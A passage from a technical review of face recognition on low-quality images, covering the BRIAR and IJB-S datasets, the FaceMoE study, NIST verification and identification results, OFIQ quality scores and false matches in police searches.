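IJB-S consists of staged surveillance video of 202 people, filmed over two weekends in settings such as a bus station, a marketplace and an embassy, using ordinary commercial cameras and a drone. In the hardest version of the test, both the probe and the gallery come from surveillance footage.

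BRIAR is larger and covers longer distances. Its test usually compares a poor video with good reference pictures. According to Cornett, Brogan and colleagues in *Expanding Accurate Person Recognition to New Altitudes and Ranges*, volunteers first posed indoors for passport-style photographs from several angles. They then stood and walked in a 10-metre square outdoors while cameras filmed them from up to a kilometre away, from masts and from drones. Most repeated the activities in different clothes so that software couldn't match them by clothing alone.

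*Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* (Jager, Cornett and colleagues, 2025) describes two more rounds of filming, one of them near Chicago in January, where cold and snow damaged some of the equipment. The collection now covers 1,760 people, 587 of whom appear only in indoor pictures used to enlarge the gallery. Each video has records of distance, camera angle, weather and turbulence. Probes are clips of 5 to 15 seconds. The face test uses only clips with a visible face and a head at least 20 pixels high, and the rest go into a separate set.

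Even with this selection, errors are common. Guo and colleagues ran AdaFace on one set of BRIAR clips, with the threshold set so that 1% of searches for people outside the gallery returned a match. AdaFace missed 51.2% of the people in the gallery. Their best system, which also repaired the video, missed 49.9%.

### The Johns Hopkins study

In *FaceMoE*, a Johns Hopkins University study, Narayan and Patel (2026) trained a network specifically for low-quality images and tested it on TinyFace, IJB-S and BRIAR. They identify three reasons why such images are difficult.

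One problem is that few frames carry useful identity information. In a clip of several hundred frames, the person may face the camera in only a few, and averaging all the embeddings dilutes those with the useless ones. Earlier systems tried to pick out the useful frames after the network had processed them. Narayan and Patel instead tried to extract more identity information from every frame.

Another problem is the difference in quality between probe and gallery images. Maps of network activity suggest that the network relies on skin texture and the details of the eyes and nose in a sharp picture, but on the broad shape of the face in a poor one. The embeddings of a sharp and a poor picture of the same person would then partly reflect different features.

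The remaining problem is that fine-tuning can make a network forget what it learned about good faces without teaching it to handle bad ones. Developers usually train a network on millions of good photographs and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of poor ones. The pretraining set here had about 4 million images of 206,000 people, while TinyFace has 7,804 training images and BRIAR has 550,000 images of only 577 people. An ordinary network trained with CosFace's loss fell from 72.74% to 71.32% on TinyFace after fine-tuning on TinyFace's own training images.

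FaceMoE tries to avoid this with a "mixture of experts". Each layer of an ordinary transformer passes every patch of the picture through the same small network. FaceMoE replaces that network with three, called experts, and a router chooses two of them for each patch:

$$y_t=\sum_{i\in S_t}w_i(x_t)\,f_i(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's current description of patch $t$, $S_t$ is the set of two experts the router chose, $f_i$ is the output of expert $i$, and the two weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Two extra terms in the loss keep the router's scores small and spread the work evenly across the experts. In theory, one expert can adapt to poor images while another keeps what it had already learned.

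The table gives false non-match rates on BRIAR, for 5,435 clips of 260 people and a gallery of 615 people.

| Model | False match rate 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer (Swin-B), no fine-tuning | 66.2% | 54.1% | 38.8% |
| CosFace, fine-tuned on BRIAR | 88.4% | 70.3% | 41.3% |
| PETALface, an earlier method for poor images | 64.9% | 44.7% | 24.6% |
| FaceMoE | 57.6% | 38.5% | 18.7% |

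The gains are large at the two more lenient settings, but at 1 in 10,000 FaceMoE still rejected more than half of the correct matches. At the same setting on IJB-C, a mixed-quality collection, a version of FaceMoE fine-tuned on TinyFace rejected only 4.7%.

In searches, FaceMoE ranked the right person first 73.1% of the time on BRIAR and 76.2% on TinyFace. Pretraining on three times as many photographs raised these scores to 74.8% and 76.4%. On IJB-S, FaceMoE scored 44.8% and PETALface 38.3%. Neither model was trained on IJB-S, so some of what they learned from BRIAR carried over to other cameras. When the threshold was set so that 1% of searches for people not in the database returned a match, FaceMoE found only 14.9% of the people who were in it. The TinyFace version scored about 99.7% on LFW.

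The improvement on TinyFace is small. Kim and colleagues' transformer, which uses landmark positions to cope with bad alignment, scored 75.80% without fine-tuning. FaceMoE's standard version scored 0.38 points higher, a difference of about 14 out of 3,728 searches.

It is also unclear how much the experts contribute. FaceMoE scored 75.10% on TinyFace without them and 75.40% when patches went to experts at random, so the full design added about one point. Narayan and Patel say that some experts change during fine-tuning while others retain their knowledge, but they measured a change of about 8% in the settings of all three.

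FaceMoE did not prevent forgetting either, although Narayan and Patel describe the loss on better photographs as minimal. In one of their comparisons, which used a transformer called ViT-B, the false non-match rate at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 rose from 4.8% for the ordinary pretrained network to 10.3% for FaceMoE on IJB-B, and from 3.1% to 7.9% on IJB-C. Dilaver and Riggan froze the original ViT-B and trained only small added modules, which they weighted more heavily for poor images. One version scored 75.99% on TinyFace, about the same as FaceMoE with ViT-B, but its false non-match rates were lower, at 5.3% on IJB-B and 3.6% on IJB-C.

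### How few pixels are enough

Narayan and Patel examined FaceMoE's failures on BRIAR and found that faces below roughly 8 by 8 pixels often had too little texture or shape for reliable matching. Other failures involved heads turned or tilted more than 60 degrees, masks and scarves, turbulence, and people who never faced the camera. Biometric Update's article on the study, *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, repeats the 8-pixel figure. That figure comes from inspecting examples and is not a measured cut-off.

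A separate experiment in the study measured the effect of size more directly, by shrinking the images in standard test sets.

| Image size in pixels | LFW | CFP-FP (frontal and profile) | AgeDB-30 (30-year age gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 × 96 | 99.73% | 96.72% | 96.25% |
| 32 × 32 | 99.61% | 94.75% | 92.53% |
| 16 × 16 | 96.06% | 80.87% | 70.51% |
| 12 × 12 | 91.71% | 72.94% | 63.48% |
| 8 × 8 | 80.75% | 62.38% | 56.23% |

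The smallest usable face size depends on how different the two photographs are, and accuracy does not drop suddenly at 8 pixels. At 16 pixels the model still judged 96% of LFW pairs correctly, but it had already lost most of its ability to match photographs of a person taken 30 years apart. A real 16-pixel face would probably be harder to recognize, since it would usually have other defects too.

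In a picture of only 64 grey values, an eye covers one or two pixels, and a change of light or a slight turn of the head can alter the values more than a change of person does. This limits recognition even though 64 grey values can form far more combinations than there are people. If two people produce the same small picture, no network can determine from it which of them it shows, and any choice between them is a guess based on what faces usually look like.

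FaceMoE improved results on the same BRIAR clips, which shows that some earlier errors came from the network. Nobody knows how many of the remaining errors a better network could correct. Several frames can contain more information than one, so a face that is too small to recognise in any single frame may be recognisable over a whole clip.

### Whether real and simulated tests rank models alike

There is too little evidence to tell, because few models appear in both kinds of test, and models with the same name often differ in their network or training data. ArcFace is the only model in both Cross-Quality LFW and OODFace, and Knoche and colleagues trained their own copy of it for Cross-Quality LFW.

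The closest comparison is between three loss functions, AdaFace, ArcFace and CosFace, each used with a 50-layer network. On LFW-C, AdaFace scored about three points higher than CosFace and ArcFace. On TinyFace, Narayan and Patel's own trained versions scored 73.5% for AdaFace, 73.0% for ArcFace and 72.7% for CosFace. AdaFace leads on both, which is mildly encouraging, but its lead over CosFace on TinyFace is only 0.8 points, or about 29 searches.

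The real tests don't always agree with each other either. Narayan and Patel tested three networks trained with the CosFace loss, before any fine-tuning on poor images:

| Network | BRIAR: correct matches accepted at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 | IJB-S: right person ranked first | TinyFace: right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.6% | 33.6% | 72.7% |
| ViT-B | 34.3% | 25.8% | 73.6% |
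| Swin-B | 33.8% | 22.5% | 72.7% |

ResNet-50 is clearly the worst model on BRIAR but clearly the best on IJB-S. The reversal might be due to the tests' different measures or to their reference pictures, which are good in BRIAR but not in this version of IJB-S. In any case, a simulated benchmark could not match both rankings. A proper comparison would run all 19 of OODFace's open models on the real datasets, with the same alignment method throughout.

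### Limits of the real datasets

A failure on real video rarely has a single identifiable cause. A clip filmed from 500 metres has fewer pixels and more turbulence than one filmed from 100 metres, and it often comes from a different camera. BRIAR's records of weather and distance let researchers compare similar clips, but the conditions still vary together.

The number of people is also small. The 5,435 BRIAR clips in the Johns Hopkins test show 260 people, or about 21 clips each, so one person with an unusual face affects many results. IJB-S has 202 people. The participants in BRIAR's third and fourth rounds overwhelmingly described themselves as white, which makes it hard to measure differences between groups. BRIAR's four rounds took place at only three locations, with a fixed set of cameras at each, so a model fine-tuned on BRIAR may partly learn characteristics specific to those cameras.

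Some of the results look better than they would in use because the tests exclude some difficult cases. TinyFace includes only faces that a detector found, and BRIAR's face test leaves out the smallest heads. BRIAR's volunteers also followed instructions and took off hats and sunglasses if they were willing. Their reference photographs were taken in the same round of filming as the videos, so the test includes almost no ageing, whereas a mugshot may be many years old.

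TinyFace and Cross-Quality LFW are public. To use BRIAR, researchers need approval from the US government sponsor, an ethics review and a signed agreement on data use. These rules protect the volunteers but limit how many outsiders can check the published results.

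## Government tests on operational photographs

Police stations, visa offices and border posts photograph millions of faces in their ordinary work. NIST uses such photographs to test face recognition algorithms from developers around the world. In late 2026, the leading algorithms missed at most one genuine match in 500 on mugshots and visa photographs, with false matches held to a far lower rate than LFW can measure. On photographs from self-service border kiosks, most of these algorithms missed about one in 27.

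### Testing at a fixed false match rate

A developer sends NIST compiled software, and NIST runs it on its own computers. Developers never see the photographs, so they can't train on them. They can still learn something by submitting software repeatedly, and one company, Paravision, is on its 23rd submission.

NIST compares the algorithms at the same false match rate, one in a million (one in 100,000 for mugshots), and reports the share of same-person comparisons that each algorithm misses.

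Accuracy on LFW is a different kind of number. Half of the LFW pairs show the same person, so

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\text{false match rate}+\text{false non-match rate}}{2}$$

and a false match counts no more than a miss. An algorithm that misses 3.72% of same-person kiosk pairs at a false match rate of one in a million would score 98.14% on balanced pairs, and perhaps more if the tester then picked the best threshold for those pairs. That looks respectable for a system that turns away one genuine traveller in 27.

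In its identification tests, NIST sets the threshold separately for each algorithm and each type of photograph, according to Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*. An operator who uses one threshold for several kinds of camera may therefore get different error rates from those NIST publishes, a weakness NIST's method shares with LFW scores. But because NIST holds the false positive rate constant, an algorithm can't lower its miss rate by accepting more strangers.

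### Verification results by type of photograph

The table gives the best results of November 2026, as reported in Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Lowest false non-match rate | Other leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot and mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.21% |
| Visa application and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.15% to 0.17% |
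| Border and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 0.29% to 0.32% |
| Kiosk and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.72% | 3.73% to 4.19% |

Visa photographs are close to the international standard for portraits. Border photographs come from cameras at immigration desks, where the light and background vary. Travellers at kiosks may not be facing the camera. The mugshot figure would be the same or higher at one false match in a million, so it isn't directly comparable with the other three.

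The lowest miss rate doubles when a second border photograph replaces the visa photograph, and that rate is then multiplied by 13 when a kiosk photograph replaces one of the two border photographs. Miss rates differ far less among the leading developers.

The kiosk figure may be a weaker measure of image quality than it seems. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026), which covers the September results, gives lower rates for a few algorithms that the November article leaves out. An algorithm from Sparktex missed only 0.53% of kiosk pairs, while the other leading algorithms missed between 3.7% and 4%. On border pairs, CloudWalk missed 0.16% and Clearview AI 0.22%. The November article gives 0.32% for CloudWalk, and neither article explains the difference.

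Neurotechnology (2026), a developer that takes part in the tests, points out that some border and kiosk photographs contain more than one face. Software that compares only the most prominent face, instead of trying every face, would sometimes compare the wrong person. This could explain why so many good algorithms have nearly the same miss rate, but it is a guess. If it is right, most of the 3.7% comes from choosing the wrong face, which better recognition of blurred or dim faces would not fix.

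The remaining errors on mugshots raise similar doubts. In the talk *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025), an executive of the face recognition company ROC, asked whether they come from identical twins, poor images or wrong identity labels. When NIST switched to a mugshot collection with more reliable labels in 2019, the measured false non-match rates of the same algorithms fell substantially.

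### Searching millions of faces

In identification tests, NIST usually sets the threshold so that 0.3% of searches for people outside the gallery return a match. If a search of 1.6 million faces amounts to 1.6 million separate comparisons, the chance of a false match in each comparison can be no more than about one in 530 million. With 12 million faces, the limit is about one in 4 billion.

The results below come from Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale in latest NIST*. They are all for one algorithm from the French company Idemia, so the differences between them come from the photographs and the galleries.

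| Probe | Gallery | Searches that missed the person |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | Mugshots | 0.05% |
| Border | Visa photographs | 0.13% |
| Webcam | Mugshots | 0.55% |
| Border | Border photographs | 1.21% |
| Kiosk | Visa photographs | 4.74% |
| Profile | Mugshots | 7.50% |

Idemia ranked first on mugshots and webcam pictures, but ninth on kiosk photographs and 26th on profiles. Fujitsu ranked first on profiles, and NEC on kiosk photographs and searches of border photographs. A buyer who chose an algorithm by its mugshot score could therefore get a mediocre one for another camera.

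Gallery size also matters, because a larger gallery needs a higher threshold. Among algorithms with results at every size, the median miss rate rose from 0.61% with 640,000 people to 1.24% with 3 million, 2.58% with 6 million and 10.34% with 12 million. In slides from April 2025, NIST describes mugshot searches as hitting "a wall", where some pairs of supposedly different people score as high as genuine matches. It suggests that twins may be the reason.

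Published miss rates mean little without the threshold. Grother (2021), who leads NIST's face recognition tests, gave an example of an algorithm that missed 0.17% of people when the right person only had to come first in the list, and 0.50% when the match also had to pass a threshold. A similar difference in criteria may be why the article on Idemia gives two miss rates, 1.11% and 0.05%, for a gallery of 12 million.

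NIST reopened the identification test on 30 November 2026 after a month's pause, using new photographs with a wider range of cameras, more variation in image quality, and longer gaps between pictures of the same person. Its announcement did not include the size or make-up of the new datasets. First-time entrants must now also have an algorithm that misses no more than 2.5% of visa and border pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. About three in ten of the algorithms with a published result would not meet this threshold, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

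### Better algorithms and better cameras

Accuracy varies much more across all algorithms than among the leaders. In the same 2025 NIST slides, an old algorithm missed 28% of genuine matches and a recent one missed under 0.2%, both at a false match rate of one in a million. An agency can lose more accuracy by continuing to run old software than by using a bad camera.

Among good algorithms, the camera affects the miss rate more than the choice of algorithm does. In March 2026 an algorithm from Iris ID ranked 112th on border pairs, with a miss rate of 1.08%, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. That is less than a third of most leading algorithms' miss rates on kiosk pairs. Ngan (2021), also of NIST, ran one algorithm on photographs from 11 capture sources within the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and its miss rate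 ranged from 0.37% to 28.23%.

Face recognition has improved fastest on the worst photographs. Klare compared the ten best recent algorithms with the ten best that were more than three years old. Accuracy on mugshots had hardly changed, but error rates had fallen by a factor of about 1.5 on visa and border pairs, 1.3 on kiosk pairs, and more than 3 on photographs of heads turned by over 45 degrees.

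Video gives the clearest view of what algorithms alone can achieve, because NIST has run new software on old footage. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same clips of people walking past cameras:

| Setting | Missed by the best of 2015 | Missed by the best of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-boarding gate | 9% | 0% |
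| Luggage area | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 26% | 1% |
| Television journalism | 62% | 20% |

A large part of the failures in 2015 therefore came from the software, because the pictures contained enough information. The number of false positives allowed ranges from 1 to 200 and the gallery size from 480 to 48,000, so the rows can't be ranked against one another. Most of the people were actors, but nobody asked them to look at the camera. The journalism clips remain hard because celebrities often appear in profile and the gallery pictures are uncontrolled too.

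The newest algorithms are still less accurate at long range. In tests with cooperative subjects and long lenses, recognition was possible at 300 metres even through strong turbulence, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond.

### Ageing

A passport can be valid for ten years, and a mugshot may be older. Operational archives are the best source of evidence on ageing because they contain photographs of the same people taken many years apart. NIST's 2019 mugshot collection covered 17 years, and NIST (2021) included searches up to 18 years after the first photograph.

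The best evidence for current algorithms is probably the search of border photographs against other border photographs. Biometric Update's 2025 article *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that the pictures in that test were taken at least ten years apart. If the 2026 results keep that gap, Idemia now misses 1.21% of people after ten years or more, half the 2.42% missed by its algorithm from a year earlier. Panasonic, in tenth place, misses 1.9%.

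Some of these misses have causes other than ageing. Idemia missed only 0.13% when the gallery held visa photographs, but those were better pictures and presumably also more recent. In verification, using a border photograph instead of a visa photograph doubled the lowest miss rate, whereas here the miss rate is nine times as high as with the visa gallery. Ageing probably accounts for much of the remaining difference.

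Even so, these results suggest that the best software can handle ten years of real ageing, at least among adults who face the camera. OODFace can't show this because it presumably ages both faces in a pair. The ageing results don't cover ageing combined with a poor camera, but the new datasets might.

### Masks drawn on real photographs

In 2020 NIST tested how well algorithms developed before the pandemic recognised people in masks. Few agencies had pictures of travellers in masks, so NIST drew masks digitally on real border photographs and compared the edited images with unmasked pictures of the same people. The best algorithms missed about 0.3% of genuine matches without masks and about 5% with them. Many otherwise good algorithms missed between 20% and 50% with masks. Masks that covered more of the nose caused more errors.

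These figures are now out of date. NIST published a second report in January 2022 on algorithms submitted after the pandemic began, and *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2024) lists both reports. The method is still useful because only the mask differs between two runs, as in a simulated benchmark, and there are enough photographs to hold the false match rate at a strict level. But unlike a real mask, a drawn one doesn't crease, cast a shadow or push a pair of glasses out of place.

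### Image quality scores and the discard test

An image quality score is a number meant to show an agency that a photograph is too poor for face recognition before a recognition attempt fails. *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ* (Busch, 2026) distinguishes a picture's fidelity, or how closely it resembles its subject, from its utility, or how much it helps a recognition system. A sharp photograph of the back of someone's head has high fidelity but no utility. Quality scores for face recognition are designed to predict utility.

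NIST tests a quality score by discarding the lowest-scoring photographs and checking whether the failed matches disappear. Yang (2025), in *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, illustrates this with eight photographs. The recognition software failed to match three of them, which had quality scores of 27, 32 and 74, and matched the other five, which scored 29, 57, 68, 94 and 97.

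| Photographs discarded | Misses with these scores | Misses with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| 1 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| 2 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 3 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The second discard raises the error rate, because it removes a photograph that the software had matched. The failed photograph with a score of 74 remains until nearly the end.

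NIST compares photographs from airport arrivals with visa photographs. It sets the threshold so that 15 accurate algorithms miss 1% of genuine matches, then discards the 1% or 5% of arrival photographs with the lowest quality scores. Ideally, discarding 1% would remove every miss, but NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* reports that quality algorithms don't always give low scores to the photographs that fail to match. They are better at finding the very worst photographs than the worst 5%. For kiosk photographs, NIST discards 20%.

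Daon's own page, *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST*, says the company had the best result in August 2025. Discarding the worst 5% of photographs reduced the miss rate from 1% to 0.30%. For 10,000 photographs, that means discarding 500 to prevent about 71 misses, so roughly 430 of the discarded photographs would have matched. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how easily a photograph can be retaken. If the traveller is still at the camera, a second attempt takes a few seconds.

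The test counts only missed matches. It can't show whether discarding poor photographs would also prevent false ones.

NIST also tests software that identifies specific defects in a photograph, such as a turned head, an open mouth or poor focus, so that the photographer knows what to fix. For some of these tests, NIST adds the defect to good photographs. It measures blur as a fraction of the distance between the eyes, which avoids a problem with the ImageNet-C settings, where the same blur radius degrades a smaller image more.

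### Three evaluations of OFIQ

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security developed the Open Source Face Image Quality tool (OFIQ), the official sample software for the international standard on face image quality, which appeared in April 2025. OFIQ gives each photograph 27 measures of particular qualities and a unified quality score. It calculates the unified score with MagFace, an open recognition network whose embeddings tend to be longer for clearer faces. Busch's slides show example faces with scores of 84, 61, 26 and 7.

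In NIST's tests, discarding photographs with low OFIQ scores reduces misses, including on 500,000 images from a visa database. But Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value 'extremely limited' for its biometrics use cases* reports that a DHS study with 16 commercial recognition systems found OFIQ's unified score to have "extremely limited utility" for the department's purposes. The systems matched many photographs that OFIQ rated very low, and filtering by the score did not substantially reduce errors. Taking another photograph sometimes did not improve quality enough to justify the effort. The researchers saw more promise in using OFIQ to choose the best of several existing pictures.

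In Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*, Christoph Busch, who works on the standard, objects that the DHS study's dataset size and choice of systems make it less relevant to OFIQ's users. OFIQ is also intended for uses outside DHS's work, such as checking the photograph taken when a traveller first registers in the European border database. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs that database, plans to use OFIQ but has not yet built it into its systems.

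Different failure rates also help reconcile the two results. NIST deliberately sets a threshold at which 1% of genuine matches fail, so there are plenty of failures to predict. If a system misses only 15 genuine matches in 10,000, as the leading systems do on visa and border photographs, a quality filter has few failures to prevent, and discarding the 100 worst-rated photographs must remove at least 85 that would have matched. OFIQ's score may also reflect which photographs are difficult for MagFace, and these won't necessarily be difficult for a stronger commercial network.

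The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, ran OFIQ on 32 million photographs and compared the quality scores with ArcFace's match scores on 2 million same-person pairs. The correlation was only weak to moderate, but OFIQ's score predicted matching better than any other factor, followed by the age of the photograph. UNHCR's analyst presented the findings in July 2026, and Biometric Update's *Face biometric image quality tool evolves with next ISO standard* describes them.

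UNHCR set a minimum score of 25 for new photographs. Of the photographs it already holds, 23.7% score below 25, but roughly 90% of those still work for recognition. UNHCR accepts rejecting some usable photographs at new registrations because the person is present and can be photographed again. It does not apply the rule to stored photographs.

A minimum score also affects some groups more than others. Women, the young and the old tend to get lower scores than men and the middle-aged, and photographs from Africa get lower scores than those from other regions. UNHCR attributes the regional gap more to poor control of lighting than to skin tone itself. It rejected separate minimums for each group as impractical where refugees of many backgrounds register together.

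### Poor photographs that match and noisy ones that do not

Commercial systems matched many photographs that OFIQ rated as very poor, yet the three cloud services in OODFace returned no comparison for 20% to 35% of corrupted pairs. These results are compatible, mainly because photographs can be poor in different ways. A low OFIQ score can come from a turned head, uneven light or a half-closed eye, all of which leave much of the face readable, whereas heavy noise alters every pixel. Cameras at border posts probably seldom produce noise as strong as OODFace's higher levels, but none of these evaluations includes a noise measurement that could confirm or refute this.

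The strength of the blur in the NIST and OODFace tests can be roughly compared. The preliminary NIST study in Yang's slides covers blur of up to 0.04 times the distance between the eyes. In a face aligned to 112 pixels, the eyes are about 35 pixels apart. OODFace's mildest defocus blur has a radius of 3 pixels, which spreads light with a standard deviation of about 1.5 pixels, or 0.043 times the eye distance. OODFace's level 1 is therefore about as strong as the strongest blur in the NIST study, and its level 5 is more than three times as strong. At level 1, the median open model scored 99.1% on LFW. Results for open models thus give a similar impression to the government tests when the damage is mild, and OODFace's alarming figures come from much stronger damage.

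Most operational comparisons also include at least one decent photograph, while OODFace seems to damage both. NIST's border results suggest that one good photograph helps, since misses double when neither picture is a visa portrait, but a doubling is far too small to explain the cloud services' results by itself.

The software also differs, since developers choose what they send to NIST and have had years to adapt to border photographs, while OODFace tested the software that cloud services were selling. The mask tests show how to separate the effect of the software from that of the pictures. NIST could add graded noise to its border photographs and run the submitted algorithms on them at the usual false match rate. If those algorithms also failed at level 3, the good operational results would depend on good cameras.

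Face detection probably explains much of the remaining difference. The cloud services mostly failed by not finding a face, and border archives contain few such failures because the equipment had to capture a usable face before it stored anything. Miss rates based on stored photographs therefore leave out travellers whose faces the camera never captured. ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech* describes DHS tests in which matching at ports of entry worked more than 99% of the time on average, while in some tests the equipment detected only 88% to 97% of faces.

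## Poor images and false matches in police searches

A police search with a poor photograph usually still returns a list of names. Most investigators search without setting a minimum similarity score, so the system always ranks someone first, however weak the match. At a border gate, the same photograph usually leads to a missed match, and an officer checks the traveller by hand.

Even when the person in the probe is in the gallery, a stranger's photograph can score higher because the probe is blurred. If the person is not in the gallery, every name on the list is wrong, however sharp the probe. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, Grother (2026) puts the software's false alarm rate in such searches at 100%, so only the human reviewer can prevent an error.

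Reviewers often make mistakes when they check the candidates a search returns. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier experiments. In one, professional examiners saw the eight most similar faces from a gallery of over a million passport photographs and picked the right person about 70% of the time. Other researchers found that longer lists led to more false alarms, and that more accurate software made the examiners' job harder because the wrong candidates looked more like the probe.

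### Where unrecognisable faces end up

A stranger can rank first in a search because the right person's score falls or because strangers' scores rise. Which happens depends partly on where the network places the embeddings of unrecognisable faces. Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, found that these embeddings, though they come from different people, gather in one region away from the clusters of identifiable people.

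The Amazon researchers took 10,000 faces and damaged a tenth of them with blur, low resolution, rotation or occlusion. A program then grouped the embeddings by distance. One group, more than 100 times larger than any other, held the unrecognisable faces. In undoctored pictures from a face detection dataset, blurred, dark and half-hidden faces also landed together, so the cause isn't simply that blurred pictures look alike. *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation* (Chai, Ng and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of cluster for very small faces, with some hard but still recognisable faces close to it.

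Some geometry shows which comparisons this affects. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between the embedding of image $i$ and the centre of the unrecognisable region. If images $i$ and $j$ show different people and have nothing else in common, their similarity is roughly

$$\cos\theta_i\,\cos\theta_j$$

Suppose the cosine is 0.7 for a badly blurred face and 0.05 for a sharp one. Two badly blurred faces of different people would then score about 0.49, which is very high for strangers. A blurred face and a sharp one would score about 0.04.

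The clustering of poor images therefore raises false matches mainly when both the probe and the gallery image are poor. If the gallery holds good mugshots or licence photographs, a blurred probe becomes less similar to all of them, including the right one. A gallery scraped from the web is riskier because it presumably contains many poor images that a poor probe could falsely match.

Deng, Xiong and colleagues also tested a remedy, and the result supports this account. They let the system answer "unsure" when either face was too close to the unrecognisable region, and counted "unsure" as "different people". At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, this cut the error rate on single images by 58%. The rule can only turn matches into non-matches, so it must have worked by removing false matches, which allowed a lower match threshold for the remaining pairs.

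The rule that both images must be poor has exceptions. Grother shows a face image of 32 by 24 pixels that scored high against a 142-pixel image of someone else, and warns against giving a network such small images at all. In another of his examples, false matches and missed matches both became more common as heads turned away from the camera.

### Experiments that degrade the probe

*Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) tested the typical police search, in which a poor image (the probe) is compared with good stored photographs (the gallery). The researchers used MORPH, a collection of US mugshots, with each person's newest picture as the probe and the older ones in the gallery. They blurred the probes at five strengths, or shrank them from 224 pixels across to as few as 28, and searched with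 the face recognition models ArcFace, AdaFace and MagFace.

With all three models, the right person's scores fell as the probes got worse, while the best stranger's scores barely changed. Eventually some strangers scored higher than the right person. With ArcFace, this happened to more than 1% of women at the strongest blur and more than 10% at 28 pixels. The probes were already aligned, so the experiment left out detection failures.

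The 28-pixel result shows how much harder a search is than judging whether two photos show the same person. In OODFace, the median open model still judged 96.7% of LFW pairs correctly when both faces were 28 pixels across. A search compares a photo with thousands of strangers as well as the right person, and it ranks the wrong person first if even one stranger scores higher.

In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) seem to have found the opposite. They generated 50,000 artificial faces and repeatedly drew a gallery of 167 faces and a set of 167 probe images, half of which had no match in the gallery. They altered the contrast, brightness, motion blur, head pose or resolution of the probes, and ran ArcFace with a fixed threshold. ArcFace missed more matches as the images got worse, most of all with blur and low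 resolution. False positives were most common near the original quality and mostly became rarer as quality fell, although low contrast and excess brightness could produce many. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate.

The two studies differ mainly in whether the search uses a fixed score threshold. Blur lowers the correct person's match score. If that score falls below the threshold, the search returns nobody. A search that has no threshold still returns whoever scores highest, even if that is the wrong person.

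Cuellar and colleagues' numbers can't be applied to police work. Each matching probe was an edited copy of the gallery picture, not a second photograph of the same person, and a gallery of only 167 faces leaves few chances for a lookalike. They conclude that face recognition remains much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even under the worst conditions. But they used error rates from high-quality face images for their comparison with fingerprints and firearms, and we can't tell from a gallery of 167 whether their conclusion holds for a gallery of millions.

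### Why changing the threshold does not solve the problem

Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, measured both errors on the same probes. They ran each search twice, once with the person in the gallery and once without, and compared three rules for accepting the top-ranked face. The first used a threshold set on good photographs. The second re-tuned the threshold for each level of image quality, which police could not do because it requires knowing the right answers in advance. The third accepted a face only if ten copies of AdaFace, trained from different random starting points, all ranked the same person first.

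The table gives results for a gallery of 12,926 people with two photographs each. The first figure in each cell is the share of searches accepted when the person was in the gallery, and the second is the share rejected when the person was not.

| Rule | Original probe | 18 × 18 pixels | 14 × 14 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set on good photographs | 99.8%, 99.8% | 33.0%, 100% | 0.9%, 100% |
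| Threshold re-tuned for each quality | 99.8%, 99.8% | 89.5%, 89.2% | 64.4%, 65.1% |
| All ten copies agree | 100%, 93.9% | 84.2%, 96.7% | 33.0%, 98.4% |

A list without a threshold rejects nobody, so it would score 100% and 0% in every column.

At 14 pixels, the ordinary threshold produces few false matches but finds too few people to be useful. An investigator who gets no result may be tempted to lower it, and some software allows this. In Grother's outline of a Clearview AI search, a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and an optional second step at 42 returns two leads. The table shows that with very poor probes, even the best possible threshold accepts a stranger in 35% of searches for people who aren't in the gallery. When the person is in the gallery and the search is accepted, the top face belongs to the right person only 66% to 84% of the time, depending on the gallery. When all ten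 copies agree, that figure is at least 97%.

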